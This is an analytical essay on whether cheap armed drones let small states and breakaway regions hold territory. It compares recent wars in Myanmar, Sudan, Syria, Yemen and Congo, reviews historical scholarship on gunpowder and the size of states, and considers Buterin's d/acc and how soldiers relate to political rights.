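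The Houthis had held Sanaa for more than three years before that period began, so drones did not win them their territory. Drones probably helped them keep it, by letting them hit Saudi oil plants and airports until the Saudis wanted a truce, which came in 2022. Iran supplied the designs and much of the equipment. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, cites experts who say that the Houthis and Lebanon's Hezbollah combined Iranian know-how with commercial parts, mainly from China. The Houthis can make some components themselves, which leaves them less vulnerable to losing a supplier than a group that receives finished drones. Nearly every government still recognizes their opponents as the government of Yemen.

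M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, had a more active patron. The group had lost an earlier war in 2013 and took up arms again in late 2021. Congo's army received its first armed drones in 2023, and a strike in January 2024 killed several M23 members, including the group's intelligence chief. The rebellion kept growing, and a year later M23 captured Goma, the largest city in the east, and then Bukavu.

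Schwartz and colleagues attribute these victories to support from neighbouring Rwanda, whose drones struck targets around Goma, and think drones tipped the balance. But UN investigators found that Rwanda had also sent thousands of soldiers, which Rwanda denies. That many trained soldiers would have made a big difference even without drones. M23 took a third city, Uvira, in December 2025 but left a few weeks later under American pressure, which suggests that its conquests depend heavily on what other governments will tolerate. At the start of 2026 it still ran Goma and Bukavu, and no country recognised its rule.

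### Myanmar

Myanmar is the best example of rebels who were ahead of the army in using drones. After the army seized power in 2021, young people who had joined the resistance fitted bombs to commercial drones. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of these drones against army posts near the Chinese border and captured dozens of towns over the following months.

The army then caught up by using Chinese drones, and China also put pressure on the rebels. The rebels had captured Lashio, the largest city they had taken, in the summer of 2024. The group that held it returned it to the army in April 2025, after Chinese mediation. Drones could not protect the group from Chinese pressure because it depended on trade across the Chinese border.

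Arnold concludes in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, published by the London School of Economics, that drones have strongly shaped the war but not determined its course. He thinks they suit China because they let it intervene lightly and deny doing so.

By the autumn of 2026 neither side was clearly winning. The resistance held more than a third of Myanmar in September, according to an estimate in YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reported a state media announcement that the army had seized a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south. The same month, DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that a Kachin force had captured an outpost in the north and cut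 one of the army's supply routes from Mandalay.

Rakhine, in western Myanmar, is the closest real case to the imagined region of two million. It has between two and three million people, and an ethnic force called the Arakan Army has controlled most of it since late 2024. Myanmar's military began an all-out counteroffensive there in the autumn. On 4 December Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported that the military had gained little. This small polity is holding out against a government with jets and Chinese drones, but that government is fighting on many fronts and can't send its full strength to Rakhine. A region facing an undistracted government could not count on the same result.

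Accurate drones can also let a government attack rebels near a border with less risk of hitting the neighbouring country and drawing its protests. This removes some of the protection that borders used to give rebels. In November, Myanmar's army began using FPV drones against resistance forces near the Thai border, resistance officials told Karen News (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). The army's artillery shells had been landing in Thailand, and the Thai government had protested.

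### Sudan

Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a fight between two parts of the state, the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The army had the drones at first. Kurtz and colleagues found 373 reported drone strikes by the army and 31 by the RSF from the start of the war to January 2025.

Sudan's army used drones to retake much of the capital region. After the RSF lost the city of Wad Madani in January 2025, its leader blamed Iranian drones and promised that his men would adapt to them as they had to jets. The RSF adapted mostly by getting its own drones. In October 2025 it captured al-Fasher, the army's last big stronghold in the western region of Darfur, with the help of Chinese-made drones reportedly supplied by the Emirates, which denies it. A UN mission found that what the RSF did to civilians there had the hallmarks of genocide.

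Sudan's war suggests that a lead in drones can disappear quickly when both sides have rich patrons. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED data showing that drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, seven times as many as in 2024, in 81 percent more attacks. Deaths per attack therefore rose almost fourfold. Neither side stopped many drones; the Arab Center reports that the army intercepted about 13 percent and the RSF 2.3 percent.

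The RSF set out to rule Sudan but has ended up holding most of Darfur, an area about the size of Spain. It declared a rival government in 2025, which no country has recognised. Drones caused nearly three quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026).

### Taking over a state and leaving one

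Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist movement with roots in al-Qaeda, was the only group in these wars to win outright. It had governed Idlib province in north-west Syria for years, behind a front line that Turkish troops helped keep quiet. It began making drones in 2019. On 27 November 2024 it attacked, took Aleppo within days, and entered Damascus on 8 December as President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

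HTS's drone crews were good after five years of preparation, and they hurt the Syrian army around Aleppo. But the army mostly stopped fighting, and Assad lost the whole country in under two weeks. His soldiers were badly paid, and the allies who had rescued him before could not do so again because Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had just killed much of Hezbollah's leadership.

Once HTS controlled Damascus, it inherited Syria's embassies, its borders and eventually its seat at the UN, so it did not need anyone to recognise a new country. Assad left no rival government behind. The Houthis had also taken a capital, but without the same result, because the government they drove out survived elsewhere with Saudi protection.

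The Kurdish-led administration in Syria's northeast wanted to keep its autonomy inside Syria. Since the war against the Islamic State, it had governed about a quarter of the country, including most of its oil. It had its own drones, tens of thousands of fighters and American support, though Turkish drones had been killing its commanders for years. In January 2026 the new government in Damascus attacked. The administration lost the cities and provinces of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor within days, partly because local Arab tribes and fighters changed sides. The United States had decided to back the new government and did not intervene. By the end of the month the Kurdish leaders had agreed to merge their forces and institutions into the Syrian state.

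So the rebels who had done best with drones became a central government and ended somebody else's self-rule within fourteen months.

The Southern Transitional Council, a separatist group in Yemen, wanted to restore the state of South Yemen, which had existed until 1990. The United Arab Emirates had reportedly given it drones. In December 2025 it overran most of the territory it claimed. Saudi Arabia then bombed its forces, the Emirates withdrew, and in January the council's leaders in Riyadh announced that it had dissolved itself.

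The table leaves out the southern separatists, who held their gains for only a few weeks. The entries for M23 and Syria's northeast describe the situation in early 2026.

| Smaller side | Who had armed drones first | Smaller side's patron | What happened to its territory | What it won politically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Azerbaijan | Armenia, which did not fight in 2023 | Lost much of it in 2020 and the rest in 2023 | Nothing; the republic dissolved |
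| Tigray | Ethiopia's government | None confirmed | Lost its capital in 2020, regained it in 2021, lost it again in October 2026 | A share in regional government from 2022, until war returned |
| Azawad separatists | Mali's government | Ukrainian trainers, by the group's own account | Lost Kidal in 2023, held it from April to October 2026 | Nothing |
| Houthis | Saudi-led coalition | Iran | Has held Sanaa since 2014 | A truce, and almost no recognition |
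| M23 | Congo's government | Rwanda | Took Goma and Bukavu in 2025 | Peace talks, no recognition |
| Myanmar's resistance | The resistance, in small drones | Little steady support | Over a third of the country in September 2026 | No recognition |
| RSF in Sudan | Sudan's army | Emirates, which deny it | Lost the capital, took all of Darfur's main cities | A rival government that no country recognises |
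| HTS in Syria | Assad's government and its allies | Turkey, in part | Took the whole capital region in December 2024 | Became the recognised government |
| Syria's northeast | Turkey, which attacked it | United States, until 2026 | Lost most of it in January 2026 | Merger into the Syrian state |

### A statistical test for small countries

Cases like these can always be told to suit a theory, so a test across many countries would help. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, attempts one, examining whether armed drones protect small countries by deterring others or embolden those countries to start more conflicts.

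Hung studied pairs of countries, with one observation per pair for each year from 2000 to 2020. A database of international crises recorded whether the two had confronted each other that year, with anything from threats to open war, and a second database recorded whether either had used armed drones. Hung then used regression to estimate the relationship between drone use and confrontation while holding constant national power, income per person, how democratic each country was, and whether the two were allies.

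Drones made no detectable difference to how often crises occurred. Pairs of countries without drones were in crisis in about 3.8 percent of years. Having drones was associated with an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the simplest model and 0.9 points after controlling for other factors, but both increases could be due to chance. Hung suggests that drones may deter attacks on some small countries while tempting others into war, so the two effects cancel out.

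A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find one. The simplest version of the test is fairly precise. With the usual margin of error, its result is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.1. Once Hung added the other factors, half the observations dropped out, and the range widened to between a fall of 3.6 points and a rise of 5.4. Crises occur in about four percent of years, so the wider range includes both their near disappearance and a doubling.

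Hung also counted a country as having drones only from the year it first used them in an attack, a practical choice because governments rarely announce what they own. But a small country whose drones deterred its enemies so well that it never had to use them counts as having none, so the thesis leaves out the successful deterrence that Hung was looking for.

The one result that stood out was that pairs with drones were about 25 percentage points less likely to have a formal alliance than pairs without drones, about half of which had one. Hung reads this as a sign that small states with drones need powerful allies less. But the measure covers only alliances between the two countries in a pair, so it does not show whether a small country had a protector elsewhere. The alliance data also end in 2012, before most small countries had armed drones. It is at least as likely that countries on bad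 terms with their neighbours are the ones that use drones.

The thesis covers only recognised countries, so it provides no evidence on rebels or breakaway regions. Its coverage also ends before FPV drones became common. Its findings on small countries are best read as inconclusive.

### How much nine wars can support

In eight of the nine cases in the table, the stronger side or its allies had armed drones first. In four of those eight cases, the smaller side lost all or most of its territory, and in the other four it held or gained some, so having drones first predicts little about the outcome.

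Outside support predicts which groups held out better than drones do. The Houthis, M23 and the RSF each had a patron that kept supplying them, and Turkey had protected HTS for years. Nagorno-Karabakh and Syria's northeast fell soon after their patrons stepped back. Nobody has confirmed that Tigray had a patron, and the Azawad separatists got some training from abroad. Myanmar's resistance is the exception. It has kept a great deal of land with little steady foreign help, though the army it is fighting is stretched very thin.

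The causation could run the other way. Governments prefer to back groups that look likely to survive, so having a patron may be as much a result of a group's strength as a cause of it. The groups with patrons also had more fighters, more money and better terrain than some of the others, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having a patron.

The verdicts can also change quickly. Kidal would have counted as a rebel success in August 2026, and Tigray might have in the last week of September, but by the second week of October both counted as failures. Sudan's army looked likely to win at the start of 2025 and much less likely by that November.

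These wars are also the famous ones. People write about the groups that took cities or lost them spectacularly, and most of the 469 groups in ACLED's count did neither. Wars that never started are missing altogether. If fear of Chad's drones has kept its rebels in Libya, no list of wars would record that success for the state, and omitting such cases makes drones look more useful to rebels than they are. Lists of wars would also miss a small country that had used drones to deter its neighbour, which makes drones look less useful to small countries than they are.

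Nearly all the drones in these wars had human pilots, so the cases say even less about autonomous weapons than Ukraine does.

None of the nine won recognised independence, but hardly any such movements did before drones either, so this is weaker evidence against the usefulness of drones than it seems. Eritrea, East Timor and South Sudan are the clearest successes since the early 1990s, and in each case the state they were leaving eventually agreed to their independence. Drones might make it harder for a government to refuse, but so far no government has given up a region for that reason.

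## Has military technology decided the size of states before?

The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that Europe had about two hundred states in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1918. Over the same period, European armies adopted cannon, muskets and fortresses that could withstand cannon. Many scholars think small states disappeared because these weapons made them too expensive to defend. If they are right, cheap weapons might make small states defensible again.

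### From cannon to tax collectors

The simplest version of the theory comes from the economic historian Richard Bean, who argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that siege artillery raised the fixed cost of defence, which a small territory has to pay in full just as a large one does. Suppose adequate fortresses, guns and garrisons cost 500,000 ducats a year, and a ruler can collect half a ducat from each subject. A state then needs at least a million people to survive. If the ruler learns to collect a whole ducat from each, half a million are enough.

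Cannon led to the end of small states in several steps, the first of which was to destroy the protection that castles had given minor lords. The Neapolitan fortress of Monte San Giovanni had held out against medieval sieges for up to seven years, but the guns of Charles VIII of France breached its walls within hours, according to a draft of *State Capacity and Military Conflict* by the economists Gennaioli and Voth (2012).

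Rulers who could afford it then built a new kind of fortress, with thick earth banks faced in brick that absorbed cannon fire. Siena, a powerful Italian city-state, ran out of money before finishing its own, and Florence annexed the city, according to an open textbook from the Rebus Community. The new fortresses strengthened the defence but still hurt small states, which couldn't pay for them. This weakens the case that drones will save small polities by strengthening the defence.

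Wars became slower because an invader had to besiege one strongpoint after another. Wars also needed more men. European armies, excluding those of Russia and the Ottoman Empire, grew from about 300,000 soldiers in 1550 to more than a million in 1780. Governments had to raise more money to pay for this. The major European powers together collected about 214 tons of silver in 1500 and 4,400 tons in 1780, and in wartime they regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on the military.

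Collecting such sums required officials, a point Tilly stressed more than Bean did. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, he compared European governments to protection rackets, since rulers charged their subjects for protection against dangers that the rulers had partly created. A king who wanted to fight had to find out who owned what, tax it, and crush or buy off the local lords who had been taxing it themselves. The tax offices and courts he set up for one war remained for the next. Prussia, for example, took the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740, put salaried officials in charge of its taxes, and more than doubled the revenue, so it could afford further conquests.

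According to Tilly, small states with rich merchants, such as Venice, did well for a long time by hiring soldiers instead of raising their own. He thought this stopped working once wars required very large armies drawn from a state's own population.

### The typical state stayed small

China became a unified empire more than a thousand years before it used gunpowder in war, so large states can form without cannon. It is harder to tell whether cannon produced them in Europe. Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped every European state he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign army occupied it, it could collect taxes, and it did not share a ruler with its neighbours. His map therefore includes many abbeys, free cities and tiny principalities that the digital atlases he started from omitted.

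The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, as the theory predicts, but a few very large states pulled that average up. In 1100 half of all states were smaller than about 15,100 square kilometres, and by 1790 half were smaller than about 290, a little less than the area of Malta.

Abramson also estimated how likely states of different sizes were to disappear, whether by conquest or merger. Among states that had already lasted a century, one bigger than three quarters of the others was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one bigger than only a quarter of them. The spread of cannon and modern fortresses made no detectable difference to this pattern.

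His explanation is that towns made some small states rich, and rich states could buy armies. Venice collected 60 percent more revenue than France in the fifteenth century. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, nearly three times the estimated size of the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War a century and a half later. Small states were most concentrated in an arc of trading towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy.

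It is difficult to prove that towns caused small states, because a small independent state may also be good for its towns. To address this, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and measured how far each square's temperature was from the ideal for growing cereals such as wheat. Places closer to the ideal could feed more townspeople. Using only the differences in town population that came from temperature, he found that doubling town population added between about 0.4 and 0.9 of a state to a square. The method assumes that temperature affected borders only through towns. That is open to doubt, since a good harvest also feeds soldiers, but he calculates that his result would hold even if temperature had a direct effect on borders about a third as large as the effect of towns.

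Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) defended Tilly in *War Did Make States*, using Abramson's own border data. They measured the concentration of territory in Europe as the chance that two places picked at random belonged to the same state. That chance rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790, although the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

Both findings can be true. If a continent has ten equal states, and one grows to cover 60 percent of the land while the rest breaks up into forty tiny states, the typical state shrinks to a tenth of its old size. Yet the chance that two random places share a ruler rises from 10 to 36 percent. Early modern Europe was somewhat like this, with many tiny states and a few large ones that held most of the land.

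Cederman and colleagues then matched the borders with 346 wars between states. Large states gained much more land in wartime than in peacetime, and those that had conquered a lot tended to conquer more. Small states were far more likely than large ones to disappear during wars, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, when events such as royal marriages and inheritances could merge two kingdoms without a battle. This difference between war and peace explains much of Abramson's survival result. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war, and the Habsburgs of Austria owed much of their early growth to marriage, while Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting.

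The wartime pattern is the relevant one for a polity whose neighbour wants its land, and it is discouraging. But it is only a correlation, because rulers chose whom to attack and presumably preferred neighbours who already looked weak. Neither study measured weapons. Together they are fairly good evidence that war enlarged the great powers, but much weaker evidence that gunpowder was the reason.

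### Why leagues of cities lost

Small states could also pool their defences. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt compared the territorial state with two rivals, the city-state and the league of trading cities. He doubts that firepower decided which one prevailed. Territorial rulers could standardise coins and weights, stop towns from leaving the costs of defence to each other, and sign treaties that bound all their subjects. They also preferred to deal with rulers like themselves, so leagues, which had no clear borders or single head, gradually lost their place in diplomacy.

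The military record of the leagues supports him. The Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, could raise more than 12,000 infantry in 1385. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army of lords, partly because some forty town representatives had to agree before its troops could manoeuvre. The Hanseatic League of northern trading cities went to war with Denmark in 1360 but couldn't make all its members take part. If a member refused to pay its share, the League could do no more than expel it.

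The city-states did better. Venice remained independent until 1797, three centuries after French guns had shown what they could do to an Italian fortress.

Small polities with drones would have good reasons to share sensors, workshops and intelligence, but they would face the same difficulty in deciding who pays and who commands. NATO's small members avoid much of this difficulty because the United States provides a large share of the alliance's funding and command.

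### When money wins battles

Medieval Europe had plenty of wars, but its kings stayed weak, so war alone can't have built strong states. In the published version of *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue that war builds states only when money is important for winning. Their model has two rulers, each of whom decides how much to spend on taking over tax collection from local lords, knowing that a war may come and that the winner will take the loser's revenue. If population makes no difference, a ruler with revenue *R* beats a rival with revenue *S* with probability

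*R*^λ / (*R*^λ + *S*^λ)

where λ (lambda) measures how strongly money affects victory.

The region of two million people faces a larger opponent that collects twenty times as much. The region wins about 35 percent of the time if λ is 0.2 and about 5 percent if λ is 1.

When λ is low, a ruler gains little by building a tax system, because a poorer neighbour has a fair chance of winning a war and taking the revenue. When λ is higher, rulers of united countries build up their tax systems and attack others, while rulers of divided countries give up because their chance of victory is too small to justify overcoming their own lords. In their draft, Gennaioli and Voth add that at a low λ war tends to move revenue from larger countries to smaller ones, which keeps the map fragmented.

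They tested the idea on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and being much richer didn't help. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and its chances improved as the gap in revenue widened. The evidence that money mattered more after 1650 is not very solid, though. Only 38 of the battles in the main comparison took place before then, and the estimated effect of money is 0.45 for the early battles and 0.62 for the later ones, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

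The evidence on taxes fits better. English revenue per head rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5, while the Ottoman figure fell slightly. Gennaioli and Voth rated how divided European states were, based on their size, ethnic mix and the number of older states on their territory. After 1650, the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next in a third of cases among the more divided states and an eighth among the more united ones.

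Poland had been one of the largest states in Europe, but by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 and only 5 percent of England's in 1780. Reforms failed in its assembly of nobles, which could act only unanimously. Poland's case suggests that Bean's minimum size depends at least as much on how well a government collects taxes as on how many people it rules.

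### How many states would be best?

Economists have also asked how many states there would be if conquest were impossible. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) weighed the savings from spreading the expense of government over more people against the drawback of sharing a government with people who want different things.

In their model, people live evenly spread along a line of length 1. Positions on the line can stand for places, or for differences in language, religion or opinion. The other symbols are:

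- *N*, the number of states, all the same size, each with its government in the middle
- *k*, the fixed cost of one government, however many people it serves
- *g*, the benefit a person gets from a government located exactly where they are
- *a*, how quickly that benefit shrinks as the government gets further away

A planner who wants the lowest total cost has two things to add up. *N* governments cost *kN*. Each state is 1/*N* long, so its most distant citizens are 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average citizen is half as far, 1/(4*N*). If we count the whole population as 1, people lose *ga*/(4*N*) in total from living at a distance. The planner therefore minimises

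*kN* + *ga*/(4*N*)

One more government costs *k* and reduces the losses from distance by about *ga*/(4*N*²). The planner should keep adding governments until these are equal, which gives

*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

Suppose the fixed cost *k* is $1 billion and *ga* is $400 billion. The best number of states is √100, or 10. They cost $10 billion to run, and people lose another $10 billion from distance. Cutting *k* to a quarter, or $250 million, doubles the best number of states to 20.

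Cheap drones would have a much smaller effect than that, because defence is only part of the cost of government. If defence makes up 40 percent of *k* and drones cut its cost by three quarters, *k* falls by 30 percent and the best number of states rises from 10 to 12.

Voters would choose differently from the planner. Alesina and Spolaore found that majority votes on borders lead to √(*ga*/2*k*) states, about 14 in this example, because a majority can vote to split a country and leave others with higher taxes and a government that suits them less. David Friedman, reviewing their later book for the Independent Institute, objected that this result assumes losses grow linearly with distance. If a small minority at the edge suffers very badly, a majority might keep a country together when a split would be better.

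Alesina and Spolaore later added war to the model. Armies are easier to afford when more taxpayers share them, so a dangerous world favours large countries and a safer one lets them break up. In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, they also warn that the break-up of large countries can lead to more local wars between the smaller ones, and that total defence spending falls less than people hope because the new countries are less able to share the cost. Alesina and Spolaore (2005) similarly concluded in *War, peace, and the size of countries* that better-defined international rights over territory can lead to more countries and more local conflicts.

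Drones could push the number of states either way in this model. They make a given amount of defence cheaper, which favours small countries, but they also make every hostile neighbour more dangerous, which is a reason to share an army with more people. The basic model also leaves out the main obstacle for a breakaway region, a central government that won't let it go, which can lead to war even when secession would benefit almost everyone.

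### Hill peoples who stayed outside states

Some people have avoided conquest for centuries without building a state. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes Zomia, the historian Willem van Schendel's name for the highlands in and around Southeast Asia. Scott's Zomia runs from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, covers about 2.5 million square kilometres and has around a hundred million people from minority groups.

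The valley kingdoms lived on irrigated rice. Rice fields stay in one place and ripen at a predictable time, so tax collectors knew where to go and when. The kingdoms were short of people and raided for slaves. Scott argued that many hill peoples descended from those who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery, and that they lived in ways that made them hard to rule. They moved their fields every few years and grew roots such as cassava, which a farmer can leave hidden in the ground until a tax collector or an army has gone. They also split into small groups with no chief who could surrender for everyone. Steep land and monsoon rain also helped them stay independent, while better weapons had little to do with it.

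Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, doubts much of this. He found little support in Burmese records for mass flight to the hills, and noted that people in the interior of Borneo lived similarly scattered lives, though they had no powerful lowland kingdom to escape. Shifting cultivation may simply suit steep, poor soil. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson objects that Scott overstates hill peoples' hostility to states, since many traded and negotiated with lowland rulers and accepted titles from them.

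Even if Scott was right about the past, he thought his account stopped applying around 1950, because roads, telephones and aircraft had let governments reach the hills. Drones extend that reach, since an army can watch and bomb a mountain village without climbing to it. But they also let villagers attack the convoys that bring soldiers and tax collectors, which makes the hills harder to govern again. Hill peoples such as the Kachin in northern Myanmar now fight with drones, but they run their own administrations, and a government with offices, schools and tax records gives up most of the protection that Scott described.

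### Running the gunpowder story backwards

If dear weapons made states larger, cheap ones would make them smaller only if most of the steps between weapons and borders reversed.

| With gunpowder | What drones would have to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon broke the castles that had protected minor lords | Stop invaders who could otherwise get through | Partly true in Ukraine, where the defence had years to build up |
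| A defence that worked became very expensive | Make it cheap, including sensors, software and crews | The machines are cheap, but much of the rest is not |
| Armies grew, so population mattered more | Replace soldiers, so that population matters less | Drones do more of the killing, but infantry still holds the ground |
| Tax revenue came to decide who won | Make revenue matter less | Doubtful, since both armies in Ukraine use drones in huge numbers |
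| Winners kept the land and taxed it | Make conquered land too costly to hold | Unclear, since the occupier can guard it with drones too |

The fourth row matters most, because all of a large state's advantages in a long war cost money. The price of one drone is a poor guide to the cost of a war. Muskets were cheap compared with a knight's horse and armour, but wars fought with muskets cost far more than medieval ones. If cheap drones lead both sides to use millions of them, λ may go up.

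If money instead comes to matter less in war (a lower λ), Gennaioli and Voth's model implies a bad outlook for small polities. Poor rulers would attack rich ones more readily, and no ruler would have much reason to build a good tax system. The region might win independence and then have to defend it against equally well-armed neighbours, with a government too weak to do much else.

It could also take a long time to find out whether drones will change the size of states. Cannon spread through Europe after 1400, but the richer side gained an advantage in battle only after about 1650. Drones are spreading much faster, though governments may not adapt as quickly.

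### What else sets the size of states

The twentieth century is the biggest problem for the view that weapons decide the size of states. Tanks, bombers and missiles made war more expensive than ever, so on Bean's reasoning states should have kept growing. Instead, large states and empires broke up before cheap drones existed. Europe's territorial concentration fell from a peak of about 37 percent during the Second World War to 17 percent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. By Cederman and colleagues' measure, Europe had last been that fragmented in the early seventeenth century. In the rest of the world, colonial empires split into dozens of new countries.

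Trade helps explain the size of states. A small country used to be poor because its firms had few customers. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore 2022) reviews research showing that lower trade barriers reduce this disadvantage and so make secession more attractive. Luxembourg can get by with fewer than a million people because it sells to the whole European Union. A region under blockade loses access to foreign customers just when it needs money for drones.

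Nationalism helped to unite Germany and Italy, but it also broke up the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. It let governments raise mass armies, whose soldiers then had a strong claim to the vote, but it made occupation harder, because people who think of themselves as a nation go on resisting after their army has lost. A breakaway region with a strong national identity has an advantage that weapons cannot supply, unless a large minority inside it identifies with the state the region is leaving.

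Until the 1930s, according to Abramson, lawyers treated a territory as a state if its government was effective. After many weak states gained independence in the 1960s, recognition by other states became more important for survival. This hurts breakaway regions, because other governments treat their land as part of the country each region is leaving. If drones help these regions hold their ground, there may be more de facto states but no new members of the United Nations.

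Nuclear weapons have protected small states as well as large ones, although on Bean's logic their great expense should have favoured the largest. Estonia is far safer inside a nuclear-armed alliance than its own army could make it. But nuclear weapons work against a region trying to leave a state that has them, because foreign governments hesitate to fight on the region's behalf. No foreign government sent its army to defend Chechnya in the 1990s, and when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments sent weapons but kept their own armies out.

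## Who holds power inside a polity defended by machines?

Even if drones kept a region's old rulers out, its two million people could end up with worse ones. Vitalik Buterin, by contrast, thinks easy defence tends to bring freer and more democratic government. Much of d/acc, his programme for speeding up defensive technology, depends on that belief.

### The argument for easy defence

Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, the last being the idea that people should speed up some technologies and discourage others. He favours technologies that protect people without needing a powerful central body to run them. His examples include air filters, vaccines that people could make locally and secure software, but few weapons. He considers resilient infrastructure more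 neglected than missile defence.

His main political example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival to good political strategy and to its mountains. He also cites the hill peoples of Zomia, though Scott's critics doubt that they adopted their way of life to escape states. His opposite example is the open Eurasian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered, he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said this produces the kind of government most of us would call dystopian.

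In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that any decentralised, democratic or liberal political structure "thrives best when defense is easy". Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest, perhaps by somebody who began by offering everyone protection. He wants defensive technology to spread power, as in Switzerland or Zomia, rather than concentrate it in an elite, as with medieval lords in their castles. His later essay *Balance of Power* is also about spreading technology to check concentrated power.

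Buterin is wary of applying this to weapons, and he does not go so far as to expect armed drones to bring better government. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy, and that it might be good if every island became impossible to attack. But he warned that people who start building weapons because of a war in Ukraine may see something completely different happening in Gaza a year later.

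### Castles made defence easy too

Easy defence is not enough to produce self-government. A stone castle let a small garrison hold out for months against an army, so a lord who had one could defy his king. The peasants whose rent and forced labour built the castle had no such power against him. After the Normans conquered England in 1066, they built castles across the country to hold down the people living around them.

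The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that power tends to concentrate where attack is stronger than defence and to disperse where defence is stronger, according to *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post about his work. Castles fit this, though they dispersed power only from kings to lords. Easy defence makes it harder for one polity to rule another, but it can also make each polity's existing rulers more secure.

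Switzerland had the same problem. The men of Uri, one of the founding cantons, governed themselves by open assembly, but they ruled the Leventina, a valley across the Gotthard pass, as subject territory and crushed a revolt there in 1755. The valley's people also lived in the Alps, but the terrain did not protect them from Uri.

Who could own and use the weapons may matter more. Swiss infantry relied on the pike. Ordinary households could afford one, but a lone pikeman was of little use, so a canton needed thousands of ordinary men who were willing to stand together. A lord needed masons and years of other people's labour to build a castle, but only a few men to hold it.

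Many households could afford an FPV drone, but turning thousands of drones into a defence takes sensors, software, communication links and workshops. Whoever controls those can exclude everyone else, much as a lord could keep people out of his castle.

### Soldiers and political rights

Andreski thought a high military participation ratio, the share of a population that takes part in war, made societies more equal. His reasoning was much the same as Noah Smith's in his later account of guns and "People Power". The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, whom Stokes-Avery quotes in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* as observing that more people gained political rights as infantry became stronger.

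Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the share of the population under arms in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average wartime share was between 1.6 and 1.8 percent in each of the first three centuries and 3.4 percent in the twentieth. They attribute the increase to railways, which could feed armies of millions that would have starved living off the land. Armies at war were about two million soldiers larger on average after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. After 1970, roughly when accurate cruise missiles arrived, the share fell back to about its level before the railways. That last finding is less secure because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

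If weapons that work without soldiers continue this trend, Andreski's theory predicts that ordinary people will lose influence. The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, but Prussia made conscription universal in 1813, and rich men's votes still counted for more than poor men's in its elections until 1918. In France, richer men could pay a replacement to serve for them until 1872, so for decades those who fought were often those with the least political say. Onorato and colleagues also treat political rights as a possible cause of large armies, so they don't test whether large armies led to rights.

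Dictatorships can also have high military participation. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared countries by the number of soldiers per thousand people. Bulgaria had 19.7 and Albania 18.9, while Norway had 9.0 and West Germany 7.8. Yet Bulgarians did not have more political rights than Norwegians. Soldiers seem to gain rights when they can bargain together or refuse to serve, and a police state can prevent both.

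Rights can also outlast the armies that may have helped to win them. *The Future of Conscription* describes how the military's role in Western European societies had shrunk by the 1970s, well before most governments there formally ended conscription. People there kept the vote. Rights would be less secure in a new polity, because it would have no long-established courts, parties or elections when it stopped needing soldiers.

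### When a few technicians are enough

The imagined region would need about 17,000 people to hold its border, or 0.85 percent of its population. That is half the share that great powers typically had under arms before the twentieth century. If autonomous weapons cut the number by nine tenths, to 1,700, the government could pay each of them $100,000 a year, ten times the average income. This would cost $170 million, less than a tenth of its $2 billion war budget. The government would not need to offer the rest of the population anything in return for military service.

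This has not happened in Ukraine, where infantry still hold the ground. If it did happen, residents would still have one source of influence where the government depended on their taxes. Onorato and colleagues discuss the argument that European rulers could raise more tax when they sought the consent of a representative assembly. A region that pays for 900,000 drones a year by taxing its citizens' earnings needs those citizens to keep working and living there, but a region with oil or a patron that supplies free drones does not.

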